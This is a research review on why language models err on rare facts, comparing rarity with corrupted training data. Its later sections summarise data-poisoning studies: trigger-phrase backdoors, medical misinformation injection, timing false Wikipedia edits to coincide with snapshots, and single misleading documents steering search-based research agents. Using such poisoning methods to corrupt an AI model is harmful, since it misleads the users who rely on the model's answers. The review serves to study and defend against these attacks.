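Without reasoning first, the model could recall about 60 percent of all the facts from little-viewed pages and 84 percent of those from popular pages. Most of the gap comes from recall. Rarity can cause errors because a model may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it too weakly to recall it when asked an ordinary question.

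Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions. That estimate now looks far too pessimistic, although the two studies' questions differed.

When models choose what to write, they seem to leave rare facts out more than they get them wrong. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models for everything they knew about a subject and compared the answers with Wikipedia and up to 20 other web pages. They measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

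| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Model's statements that the sources support | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Facts in the sources that the model gives | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Model's statements that the sources support | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Facts in the sources that the model gives | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
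| Llama 4 Scout | Model's statements that the sources support | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Facts in the sources that the model gives | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave far fewer of the available facts about obscure subjects than about popular ones, but the share of its statements that the sources supported was only a few percentage points lower. A test that demands one particular fact will therefore show a larger accuracy gap between popular and obscure subjects than a user sees when asking for a general description. An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false, since the sources may not mention it.

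### Language and region

Smaller models can fail most questions about local subjects, even popular ones. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) drew 791,060 facts from the Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English, and classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right.

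The share of unknown facts ranged from 67 percent for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93 percent for Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic. The share fell only a little with popularity. For Gemma 4 12B in Arabic, it was 91 percent in the least-viewed tenth and 82 percent in the most-viewed tenth. The automatic grading rejected some correct answers, so the true shares are somewhat lower.

Although the facts came from the Arabic edition, models did better when asked in English. Gemma 4 12B reliably gave the right answer for 10 percent of the facts in English and 6.5 percent in Arabic. The right answer is the same in both languages, so false sources probably don't explain most of the difference. A more likely explanation is that the model was trained on much more English text and can't reliably use what it learned there to answer in Arabic.

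Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the facts are missing from the models, while Calderon and colleagues conclude that most rare facts are stored. They may disagree because they tested different models. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had failed to store 85 percent of the facts they tested, compared with 23 percent for the largest. Aijaz and colleagues tested no model larger than 120 billion parameters. They also did not show models the text leading up to a fact, which might have revealed some stored facts that direct questions missed.

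The five models also tended to lack the same facts. When one model lacked a fact, a model from another family lacked it too in 76 to 99 percent of cases, 4 to 22 percentage points above the second model's overall rate of lacking facts. Similar training data would explain this. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that questions with many relevant documents in one usually had many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A second model is therefore a poor independent check on an obscure fact.

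The evidence on regions is thinner. A survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describes a test in which models accurately ranked American holidays by popularity but did much worse on holidays in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Fewer people write about those holidays online, and probably fewer check what others write, so either less text or less checking could explain the result.

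None of these studies tested recent models with live web search. Aijaz and colleagues simulated an idealised search, which raised Gemma 4 12B's accuracy on the Arabic questions from 8.5 to 87 percent. Real searches sometimes return nothing or an inaccurate page, so 87 percent is an upper limit.

### How true documents can lead to false answers

A model can be wrong about rare facts even if every document in its corpus is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

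Imagine a corpus with ten true statements about birthdays. Six are about Einstein, two are about Marie Curie, and two other people have one each. The people mentioned only once account for 20 percent of the statements, which is called the singleton rate. Alan Turing developed a method that uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement would be about somebody new. A model that imitates this kind of text will therefore give birthdays for people outside the corpus about 20 percent of the time. It has no information about those dates, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

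The model may have memorised the birthdays of people mentioned only once in the corpus. These people matter to the argument because their number indicates how many others are absent from the corpus.

In the general result, err is the model's error rate, sr is the singleton rate, and N is the number of training statements. E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

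err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Ordinary training tends to keep δ small. The term before δ allows for chance in the sample. With only ten statements, that term is so large that the bound is useless. With 100 million statements, 20 million of them about people mentioned once, sr is again 20 percent. The terms for E and N subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points from that, so if δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18 percent of the time.

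*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in simulations that errors rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples halved the error rate in some cases. The extra weight also made δ larger, so the result is consistent with the bound.

The bound applies to a model that has finished its main training on text and has a small δ. Further training can teach the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by giving no points for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score. They expect false documents to cause additional errors, but the proof doesn't cover those errors.

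### Why accuracy tests miss copied errors

Corruption alone would have to be very common to explain the gap that Calderon and colleagues found. If Gemini 3 Pro could learn and recall what little-viewed pages say as well as it does for popular ones, about 29 percent of the facts on little-viewed pages would have to be false for errors alone to lower its score from 84 to 60 percent. Semnani and colleagues found that 3.3 percent of Wikipedia's facts contradicted something else on the site. That figure misses many errors, but nothing suggests that the real error rate is close to 29 percent.

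Even then, most of the false facts wouldn't have lowered the score, because the test's correct answers come from Wikipedia. A model that had learned a false date from an article would usually be marked right for repeating it. With the false end date in John Bullock Clark's article, for example, a test built from the November 2024 snapshot could have marked 10 May 1865 right and the true date, 18 March, wrong.

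Calderon and colleagues used web searches to discard questions with more than one answer. This probably removed some errors of this kind, but it also means the test can't measure how often models repeat them. Aijaz and colleagues checked 1,500 of their answers against the source sentences in the Arabic Wikipedia and found no contradictions, but this check can't show whether those sentences are true.

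False training data can still affect the results. A model might have learned an error that Wikipedia's editors fixed before the researchers wrote the test, or a false claim from another website. But models probably do worse on obscure topics in these studies mostly because those topics are rare in the training data. Models may be even less accurate on obscure topics than the tests suggest, because the tests mark an answer as correct when it repeats an error from the source of the answer key.

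### How to tell rarity from corruption

The most direct test would compare a model's accuracy on facts that are mentioned equally often in the training corpus but have different numbers of watchers. None of the studies in this section does this or compares accuracy with watcher counts in any other way. But much of the necessary data exists. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) separately measures how often subjects appear in the training data of OLMo, an open model, and how many views their Wikipedia pages get.

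A researcher could count the recent editors of each Wikipedia page and pair facts of the same kind, such as birth dates, that are mentioned equally often but come from pages with different numbers of editors. The correct answers would have to come from sources outside Wikipedia, such as official registers. If rarity were the only cause, the model should be as accurate on facts from pages with few editors as on facts from pages with many.

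The effect could be small. If corruption lowered accuracy from 60 percent on well-watched pages to 57 percent on little-watched ones, a researcher would need about 4,200 facts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Copied text is another difficulty. If 100 websites reproduce one Wikipedia article, the corpus contains 100 copies of each fact and each error, all from one source.

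It may be easier to start with a model's wrong answers and search for them in its training data. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, did this for some of the errors made by 14 older models. They sorted the errors into three types:

- the corpus contained the correct fact, but the model still got it wrong
- the corpus contained the false statement, or a true one that the model used out of context
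- the corpus contained neither, so the model made something up

The causes differed between subjects. The names of nonexistent software packages that models used in programs were often in the training data, but so were the correct universities for American senators whose universities the models got wrong. The package errors look more like corruption, but they may not all come from mistakes in the data. A programmer might have used one of those names for a private file, which would be correct in that program but wrong in anyone else's.

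Finding a wrong answer in the corpus also doesn't prove that the model learned it there. Giordano and Razniewski report a model that gave 1977 as the birth year of the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, while Wikipedia gives 1970. A very large corpus could easily contain a different Robbie Ryan born in 1977. Retraining the model without the suspect document would settle the question, but it would be very expensive.

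Models can invent facts without a false source to copy. Giordano and Razniewski asked models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts. GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

Asking a model the same question several times can help show whether it is guessing or has learned a false answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Such different answers suggest guessing, because a model that had learned one false date would be more likely to repeat it.

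A repeated wrong answer is weaker evidence of a false source, because models also repeat some of their guesses. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked three models about texts that redefine familiar words, but left out the definitions. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, and their stated confidence did not reliably show when they were wrong. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that when models choose a wrong answer from a list, they tend to pick one with a widely read Wikipedia page. Several models could therefore agree on a famous wrong name that no document had given as the answer.

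A fair comparison would need a control group. Suppose a model repeats the same wrong birth date for 40 of 100 people whose pages contained a false date, and for 15 of 100 similar people whose pages did not. Only the difference, 25 in 100, would be evidence that the false dates affected the model's answers, and that evidence would be stronger if the model repeated the dates on the pages. Aijaz and colleagues already have eight answers to each of their questions, so someone could check how often the wrong answers match.

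### The two causes need different remedies

If a model is wrong because a fact is rare, its developer can add more text about the subject, let the model search, or train it to decline to answer when its confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models the penalty for a mistake. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above 90 percent.

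Models' internal activity carries some information about which facts they can't recall. Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple program to read Gemma 4 12B's internal activity before it answered. Given one fact the model could recall and one for which all eight of its answers had been wrong, the program identified which was which about 92 percent of the time. They also simulated a system that answered a question only if a trial answer had been correct. Wrong answers fell from 90.3 to 1.6 percent of all questions, while right answers fell from 8.5 to 6.9 percent. A real system would do worse, because it couldn't look up whether the trial answer was correct.

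These remedies do little against corruption. A model that has learned the same false date from every document may well be confident in it, and so won't decline to answer. A search can lead back to the page that contains the error, and training on more copies of that page would make the model more likely to repeat it. The developer needs to correct the error or find sources that don't contain it.

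Removing little-watched pages on the assumption that they are corrupt can make a model less accurate. Suppose 1,000 claims appear only on such pages, 950 of them are true, and a model learns 60 percent of them, true and false alike. It will give 570 right answers and repeat 30 errors. If the developer removes the pages, the model loses the 570 right answers along with the 30 errors. A model that guesses when it doesn't know will then guess about all 1,000 claims instead of 400.

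## Following known errors into training data and model answers

Accuracy tests can miss copied errors, but researchers can avoid this problem by starting with known errors. Some take mistakes that an official body has corrected and search training data for the uncorrected versions. Others write false statements, train a model on them and examine its answers. The searches mostly test the second premise, that long-lasting errors end up in training data, and the training experiments test the third, that models repeat them.

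### Official corrections missing from the data

The EU corrects mistakes in its published laws by issuing corrections called corrigenda. The RFC Editor, which publishes technical standards for the Internet, keeps a public list of verified errors in them, and scientific journals retract papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched four public training datasets for errors that these bodies had already announced.

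| Source of the errors | Dataset | Errors still present |
|---|---|---|
| EU laws | EurlexResources, a legal dataset | 1,989 of 2,082 (95.5%) |
| EU laws | FineWeb-2, web pages in French and Italian | at least 124 of 1,764 (7.0%) |
| Internet standards | a sample of FineWeb, web pages in English | at least 60 of 2,321 (2.6%) |
| Retracted papers | peS2o, scientific papers | about 12,200 of 38,422 (32%) |

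EurlexResources contains EU laws as they were first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in it, so it was bound to contain nearly every mistake that was later corrected. The web figures are lower because an error could appear only if some website had copied the passage containing it. The search for errors in Internet standards also covered only about a 150th of FineWeb.

Many of the legal mistakes matter. In a random sample of 100 mistakes from EurlexResources, 46 changed the law's meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the range of cases the law covers. Changes to the range of cases are the most debatable, and excluding them leaves 20. In one example, the French text of a 2002 directive set the minimum time for keeping certain records at one year instead of two.

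peS2o contained no mention of the retraction for about 79 percent of the retracted papers. Only about 27 percent of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results, so many of the retracted papers may not be wrong.

Someone had noticed each of these errors, and an official body had confirmed it. But a corrigendum is a separate document that gives the correct wording and leaves the law's original text unchanged. In the simple model of correction, the original text has a correction rate of zero, however many lawyers study it. On Wikipedia, a correction replaces the error, so the next snapshot is right. A count of watchers can therefore predict the quality of training data only if their corrections change the text that developers collect. The EU publishes consolidated laws that include the corrections, but EurlexResources doesn't use them.

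The audit also has weaknesses. One AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did the reading and classifying, and a law student checked only the legal examples and a few other passages. Six of the checks Gracia planned in advance failed. In one, the rule for finding uncorrected laws was right in only 24 of 30 test cases, though a revised rule was right in all 30 of a new set. Gracia is also a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the audit and has filed patent applications. However, Gracia reports the failed checks and lost bets, which makes the audit easier to trust. The 95.5 percent figure is also plausible for a dataset with no corrigenda.

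### What models answered about the corrected passages

Gracia also wrote 59 questions about serious corrections and put them to five models without giving them documents or search. Of the 295 answers, 167 gave neither the uncorrected version nor the corrected one, and in one the model said it did not know. Of the remaining 127 answers, 57 (45 percent) gave the uncorrected version.

This is weak evidence that the models had learned the errors. A model that picked one of the two versions at random would be wrong about half the time, which is within the result's 95 percent interval of 31 to 60 percent. The audit also had no comparison questions about passages that never needed correcting.

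When Gracia showed the models both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53 percent of the time. The four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. They nearly always chose correctly once the versions had dates and labels, so they had apparently lacked information about which text applied.

A more direct test found no effect. Gracia compared a legal language model, trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources, with the general model it was based on. If the legal dataset had taught the errors, the legal model should have given the uncorrected wording a higher probability than the corrected wording more often than the general model did. It did so in 53.0 percent of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6 percent for the general model. The audit thus shows that known errors reach training data, but not that they reach model answers.

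### Why models tolerate random noise

Researchers can add errors before or during training to see how they affect a model. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on web text in which they had replaced some tokens (words and pieces of words) with random ones. They trained for longer to make room for the random tokens while keeping the amount of correct text the same.

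The model's loss on clean text was 2.87 with no noise and 3.59 when half the tokens were random. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.

Peng and Jin call this a modest increase, although it means that the typical probability of the right token fell by half, from 5.7 to 2.8 percent. Even a model that had learned the clean text equally well would reserve half its probability for random tokens, because it would have learned that half the tokens were random. That would raise its loss by ln 2, to 3.56. The real model's loss was almost as low, so the noise hardly damaged what it learned from the correct text.

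Random errors largely cancel out in training. Each example pushes the model's internal numbers in some direction. Peng and Jin measured how closely these pushes aligned, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Pairs of clean examples averaged 0.52, while pairs of corrupted ones averaged 0.001. Averaging more examples at once reinforced the clean pushes and mostly canceled the random ones.

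However, a false date differs from a random token in the middle of a sentence because many people may copy the date, while nobody else is likely to write the same token in the same place. When Peng and Jin gave images systematically wrong labels, an image classifier's accuracy collapsed, which hadn't happened with random labels.

### Why consistent errors do more harm

Suppose 100 documents mention a woman's year of birth, and only 40 have it right. If the errors in the other 60 are unrelated and spread evenly over 20 years, each wrong year appears three times, and the right year is still by far the most common answer. If all 60 copied the same wrong year from one source, that year outnumbers the right one 60 to 40. Both cases have the same number of false documents, but in the second their errors aren't independent.

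Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models do more than count in this way. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He added up the probability that a model gave to every possible wrong solution. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50 percent.

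When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave 59 percent to the correct solution. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, it gave about 49 percent. Larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, showed a similar difference. These models mildly favored the truth over random errors but not over a consistent falsehood. The smallest models showed no preference for the truth even when the errors were random. In a different experiment, the correct answers were favored over one false rule, for reasons that remain unclear. Krestnikov has withdrawn some stronger claims from an earlier version of the paper.

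When the errors were consistent, the model favoured whichever rule appeared more often. It preferred the false rule in 72 percent of comparisons when that rule appeared in 60 percent of the solutions, and in 90 percent when it appeared in 80 percent. Ordinary text gave a similar result. Models trained on an equal mix of real Wikipedia paragraphs and paragraphs with "France" always changed to "Japan" didn't favour the real ones.

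An uncorrected error could therefore do more harm on a little-covered topic. Suppose ten websites copy a false date from Wikipedia. If 1,000 other documents give the true date, the false one makes up 1 percent of the mentions. If only two others give it, the false date makes up 83 percent. Having few watchers also makes the error last long enough for people to copy it.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) confirmed that the proportion of false text matters. They gave further training to four existing models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on many versions of 52 facts. When a tenth of the versions were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27–33 percent when half were false, and to more than 55 percent when nine-tenths were. Unexpectedly, the models' preferences shifted more on common facts than on specialised ones.

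If thin coverage in the original training data made a fact easier to overwrite, the specialised facts should have shifted more than the common ones. However, a common fact's main protection in an ordinary corpus is that true documents about it far outnumber false ones, and Churina and colleagues removed that protection by exposing the models to the same mixture for every fact. Their result counts against the idea that earlier learning protects common facts, but they didn't test what happens when a fixed number of false documents competes with many true ones or with few.

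### How many false documents it takes

Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful text where somebody will collect it for training. Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, so poisoning would become harder as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered instead.

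In one study, researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Some of the training documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

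This result and the finding that frequency matters can both be true. Hardly any ordinary document contains the phrase, so the poisoned documents supply nearly everything a model can learn about it. Adding a billion words on unrelated subjects wouldn't contradict them. In this respect, the phrase resembles a topic with almost no coverage.

Writing gibberish on cue is also much simpler to learn than a false belief about the world. Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

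Two experiments with false facts give very different numbers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model further on 40 false facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports how many artificial documents it usually took to make models' answers agree with a false fact.

| Study | What the documents taught | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a certain phrase | 100 documents failed and 250 worked |
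| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | 40 false facts | The model accepted 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500 |
| *Believe It or Not* | False facts of varying plausibility | Agreement typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents |

The studies used different facts and different tests of acceptance, so no single number of documents applies to every error. Implausible facts needed more documents than plausible ones. An off-by-one date, the kind of error that often survives on Wikipedia, is very plausible, and a model may not have already learned the true date. Such an error would probably need fewer documents than a claim that contradicts the rest of the model's training data.

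One uncorrected page with no copies probably has little influence on a model. The 8 percent acceptance rate for a single document may even include some false answers that the model would have given anyway. The third premise is therefore more likely to hold for errors that have spread to many sites than for errors on only one page.

### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in The Pile, a training dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements, yet they scored as well on the usual medical tests as models trained on the original data.

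Tangermann's news article *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* describes an experiment with false text about vaccines. The text made up 2,000 articles, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, and harmful content rose by 4.8 percent. The headline's claim that the whole model "becomes compromised" greatly exaggerates this result.

The figure of 0.001 percent is also less surprising given that most of the 100 billion tokens had nothing to do with vaccines. If 20 million of them did, a million false tokens would be about 5 percent of the text on the subject. To judge how exposed a topic is, a developer would need to know the share of false text within that topic rather than within the whole corpus.

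Alber and colleagues also filtered the models' output by comparing it with a database of medical relationships. The filter caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that 81.3 percent of the passages the filter flagged were harmful, so almost one in five was a false alarm. Such a filter depends on someone having already recorded the correct relationship, which is less likely for an obscure drug than for a common one.

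A supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* classes a source of training data as stable if people moderate it in a structured way and as vulnerable if they don't, which comes close to sorting sources by their watchers. PubMed, a database of medical research, counts as stable because of peer review, while GitHub, Stack Exchange and the open web count as vulnerable. The supplement also classes Wikipedia as stable, but with a warning that vandalism of its less popular articles may go unnoticed.

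These labels describe how hard it is to plant misinformation in a source, not how much of the source is wrong. Peer reviewers check a paper before publication and usually don't check it again. Gracia searched peS2o for a set of retracted health and biology papers and found about 8,800 of them, nearly half. A source can therefore have strict entry checks and still supply thousands of documents that its editors have withdrawn.

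### A false story can outlast a false number

Asking a model for a fact may not show everything it has learned from a false document. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examined this with Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts said that 183 arsonists had been arrested in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

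The researchers trained copies of one model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them or on unrelated text. They then gave each copy requests such as writing a public briefing about the fires. Most of the requests didn't mention arson. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the unrelated text.

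Some of these answers left out the false number but kept the story about arrests. A test that covered only the number of arrests could have missed them. Counting these answers as errors is a little harsh, since police did charge 24 people, and saying there were arrests for arson is less wrong than saying there were 183. The result varied between training runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12.

Tian and Rizoiu found a different mismatch when they trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", repeating each one 1,000 times. When the models had to choose between the true and false capitals, they chose the false one at least 95.8 percent of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did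 after training on true statements. But it also picked other wrong cities more often, and its accuracy fell by up to 26 points.

Later training on the true facts corrected the direct answers but not the decisions based on them. If this also happens in larger models, fixing a page and retraining on it may remove less of an error's influence than a simple quiz would indicate.

### The timing and age of Wikipedia snapshots

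People can keep using a snapshot, with all its errors, for years. Krestnikov's experiments, published in 2026, used a Wikipedia snapshot from 1 November 2023, which must contain the false date in the article on John Bullock Clark.

The older a snapshot is, the more of its errors are already known. Suppose errors of a certain kind last four years on average and have a constant correction rate. After three years, editors will have corrected 1 − e^(−3/4), or 53 percent, of those in the snapshot. If errors last a week on average, editors will have corrected practically all of them. A newer snapshot would leave out these corrected errors but include some new ones, so the total would fall only if the site had become more accurate.

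So far we have assumed that errors arrive at random times. The supplement to Alber and colleagues' paper repeats a warning from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that somebody could time a false edit to coincide with a snapshot. Such an error could enter the copy as surely as one that lasts for years, even if editors correct it within minutes, so having many watchers would offer less protection than the simple model predicts.

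Wikipedia's public edit histories could show whether people time false edits to be captured in snapshots. If they do, edits that were later reverted should be unusually common just before each snapshot, a pattern that ordinary vandalism should not produce.

### Learned, retrieved or made up

Some false answers come from retrieval instead of training. In November 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry because Alexa, its voice assistant, had given antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers. Tian and Rizoiu attribute these to misleading websites Alexa drew on. Removing the source can fix this kind of error quickly, whereas an error learned in training stays until someone retrains the model.

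Retrieved errors also seem to need far less repetition to affect answers. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested programs that search for documents and write reports from them. Without misleading documents, none of the six combinations of program and model reached the false conclusions the researchers were looking for. With one misleading document, they did so in 54.7 percent of cases on average. With two to five, the rate was between 58 and 61 percent.

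In the experiment on 40 false facts, by contrast, acceptance rose from 8 to 28 percent as the number of training documents increased from one to 100. The two results aren't directly comparable, and a misleading document on the real web would first have to appear in the search results. Still, a single unwatched page seems much more dangerous when a program is reading it than when it is one of billions of pages in a training corpus.

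Invented diseases and people are good for studying both routes because no true text about them exists. But a chatbot's description of an invented disease doesn't necessarily come from text about it, since models also make up facts about things that don't exist, as Giordano and Razniewski found. A name that sounds like a skin condition may be enough for a model to produce a plausible list of symptoms.

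Details that nobody could guess are better evidence of a shared source. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, which again suggests guessing. If several chatbots gave the same invented title, or the same false answer about where doctors first described a disease, they would probably have got it from the same page.

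Someone could then turn off the chatbot's search to test whether it learned the detail in training or retrieved it. If the chatbot repeats the detail only with search on, it retrieved it. If it still repeats the detail without search, it probably learned it, and an older model trained before the page existed should be unable to repeat it.

Researchers could use Wikipedia's old hoaxes to test models without publishing new falsehoods. For example, they could ask a model trained on a snapshot containing the article on Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, where Moertel was born, without letting it search. Less famous hoaxes would be more useful, because a model may have learned Moertel's birthplace from a later article that says it is false.

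### Propaganda networks and topics with little coverage

Some networks of websites publish large amounts of a government's propaganda, and chatbots have sometimes repeated their claims. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is deliberate seeding, in which the networks publish so much in order to get their claims into training data and search results. The other is that chatbots repeat these claims mainly on subjects that little else has been written about, where a search finds the propaganda and nothing to contradict it.

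The experiments on false documents show that both explanations are possible. A hundred documents about a false fact affected a model more than a single document did, which supports seeding. The bushfire experiment also shows that false posts can change a model's answers on a subject that the world's press covered heavily, although those posts came at the end of training with no true accounts mixed in. In ordinary training, a propaganda network's articles would have to compete with everything else written about the subject.

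For chatbots that search, the experiments fit the second explanation better. One misleading document had almost as much effect as five, so publishing thousands would add little once a search had found the first. A large network might still matter because it covers many small subjects, which makes it more likely to have a page that matches an unusual question.

The explanations are compatible, since a propagandist could choose subjects that nobody else covers. A chatbot's answers can show whether the amount of propaganda or the lack of other coverage matters more, but not what the publishers intended. A researcher could choose claims that appear in the same number of propaganda articles but have different amounts of independent coverage, and ask about each claim with search on and off. A second set of claims could have equal independent coverage but different amounts of propaganda.

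If the amount of propaganda matters most, developers should be able to solve much of the problem by blocking the network's websites. If the lack of other coverage matters most, blocking them would leave the chatbot without sources, and it would then need to say that it had found no reliable source instead of guessing.

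## Selecting, labelling and auditing training data by how closely it is watched

A developer who expects closely watched text to contain fewer errors could train only on that text, label each text with its source so the model can learn which sources to trust, or check little-watched text more carefully. Researchers have tested the first two methods, but mostly with popularity measures or lists of sources instead of counts of watchers. These tests show whether a developer can use such signals, but not whether watchers reduce errors.

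### Votes and stars as filters

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to. Each link needed at least three karma, roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. This gave OpenAI about 8 million documents. OpenAI treated the score as a sign that people had found a page interesting, educational or funny, so a page didn't have to be accurate to qualify. GPT-2 did much better than earlier models, but it was also much larger, so its success doesn't show how much filtering by votes helped.

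Developers of code models used GitHub stars in the same way. According to *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024), the GitHub part of The Pile came from projects with more than 100 stars, and PolyCoder's training data came from projects with at least 50.

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether filtering training data by project stars helps. They trained one model with 1.1 billion parameters on 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript code, and another only on the files from projects with at least five stars. They trained three more to test filters based on the files themselves. Every model trained on 118 billion tokens.

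The researchers then removed single lines from working functions and counted how often each model restored the exact line.

| Training data | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 64% | 61% | 42% |
| Only projects with five or more stars | 54% | 57% | 37% |
| Only files with a reasonable share of comments | 62% | 59% | 44% |
| Fewer near-duplicates | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| No files that break into unusually short tokens | 67% | 65% | 45% |

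The star filter gave the worst result in Java and Python and tied for the worst in JavaScript. When the models had to write whole functions, with 100 attempts at each problem, the one trained on starred projects solved 3 to 6 percentage points fewer problems than the one trained on everything.

The star filter removed 69 percent of the data, far more than the other filters, so the model may have done worse because it had less to learn from. Ben Allal and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because the gap appeared early in training. At about three characters per token, the starred files would have lasted for roughly a quarter of the training before any had to be repeated, so repetition probably didn't cause an early gap. A lack of variety still could have, since a few popular projects may contain fewer kinds of code than many obscure ones.

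The experiment did not include a model trained on a random 31 percent of the files. If such a model had done as badly as the one trained on starred projects, that would have shown that the stars were uninformative, not harmful. The tests also measured whether models could write short working functions, not whether their code had security flaws, so starred projects might still contain fewer bugs per line. But more than 40 percent of the files came from projects with no stars, and discarding them evidently removed something useful from the training data.

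### Teaching a model which sources to trust

Labelling keeps all the text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can use a source's record to learn how much to trust its new statements. They used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a set of facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with meaningless aliases. For example, "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra.

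The first stage of training used definitions, such as a statement that xyz is Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers (if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen), while those with the unreliable tag never did.

In the second stage, the model read true definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions or answers about them. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those defined with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs with different tags and aliases. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned to treat them differently in the first stage.

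The gap was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. But on these questions, the model did even better with a third tag it had never seen. The researchers couldn't explain this result, which leaves open whether a good record makes a model trust a source more than an unknown one, or whether a bad record only makes it trust a source less.

The researchers also varied how often the tags were right. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored them. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time, the model believed false definitions with that tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. Labelling well-watched pages as trustworthy could therefore make a model more likely to believe their remaining errors. The Wikipedia article on John Bullock Clark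 had the site's highest rating, so its false date would have received the best possible label.

The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened when each training update averaged over more examples. Leading models have far more parameters, but their developers also average over many examples per update, so we can't infer from this experiment on artificial data how strong the effect would be in those models.

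### Web addresses as labels

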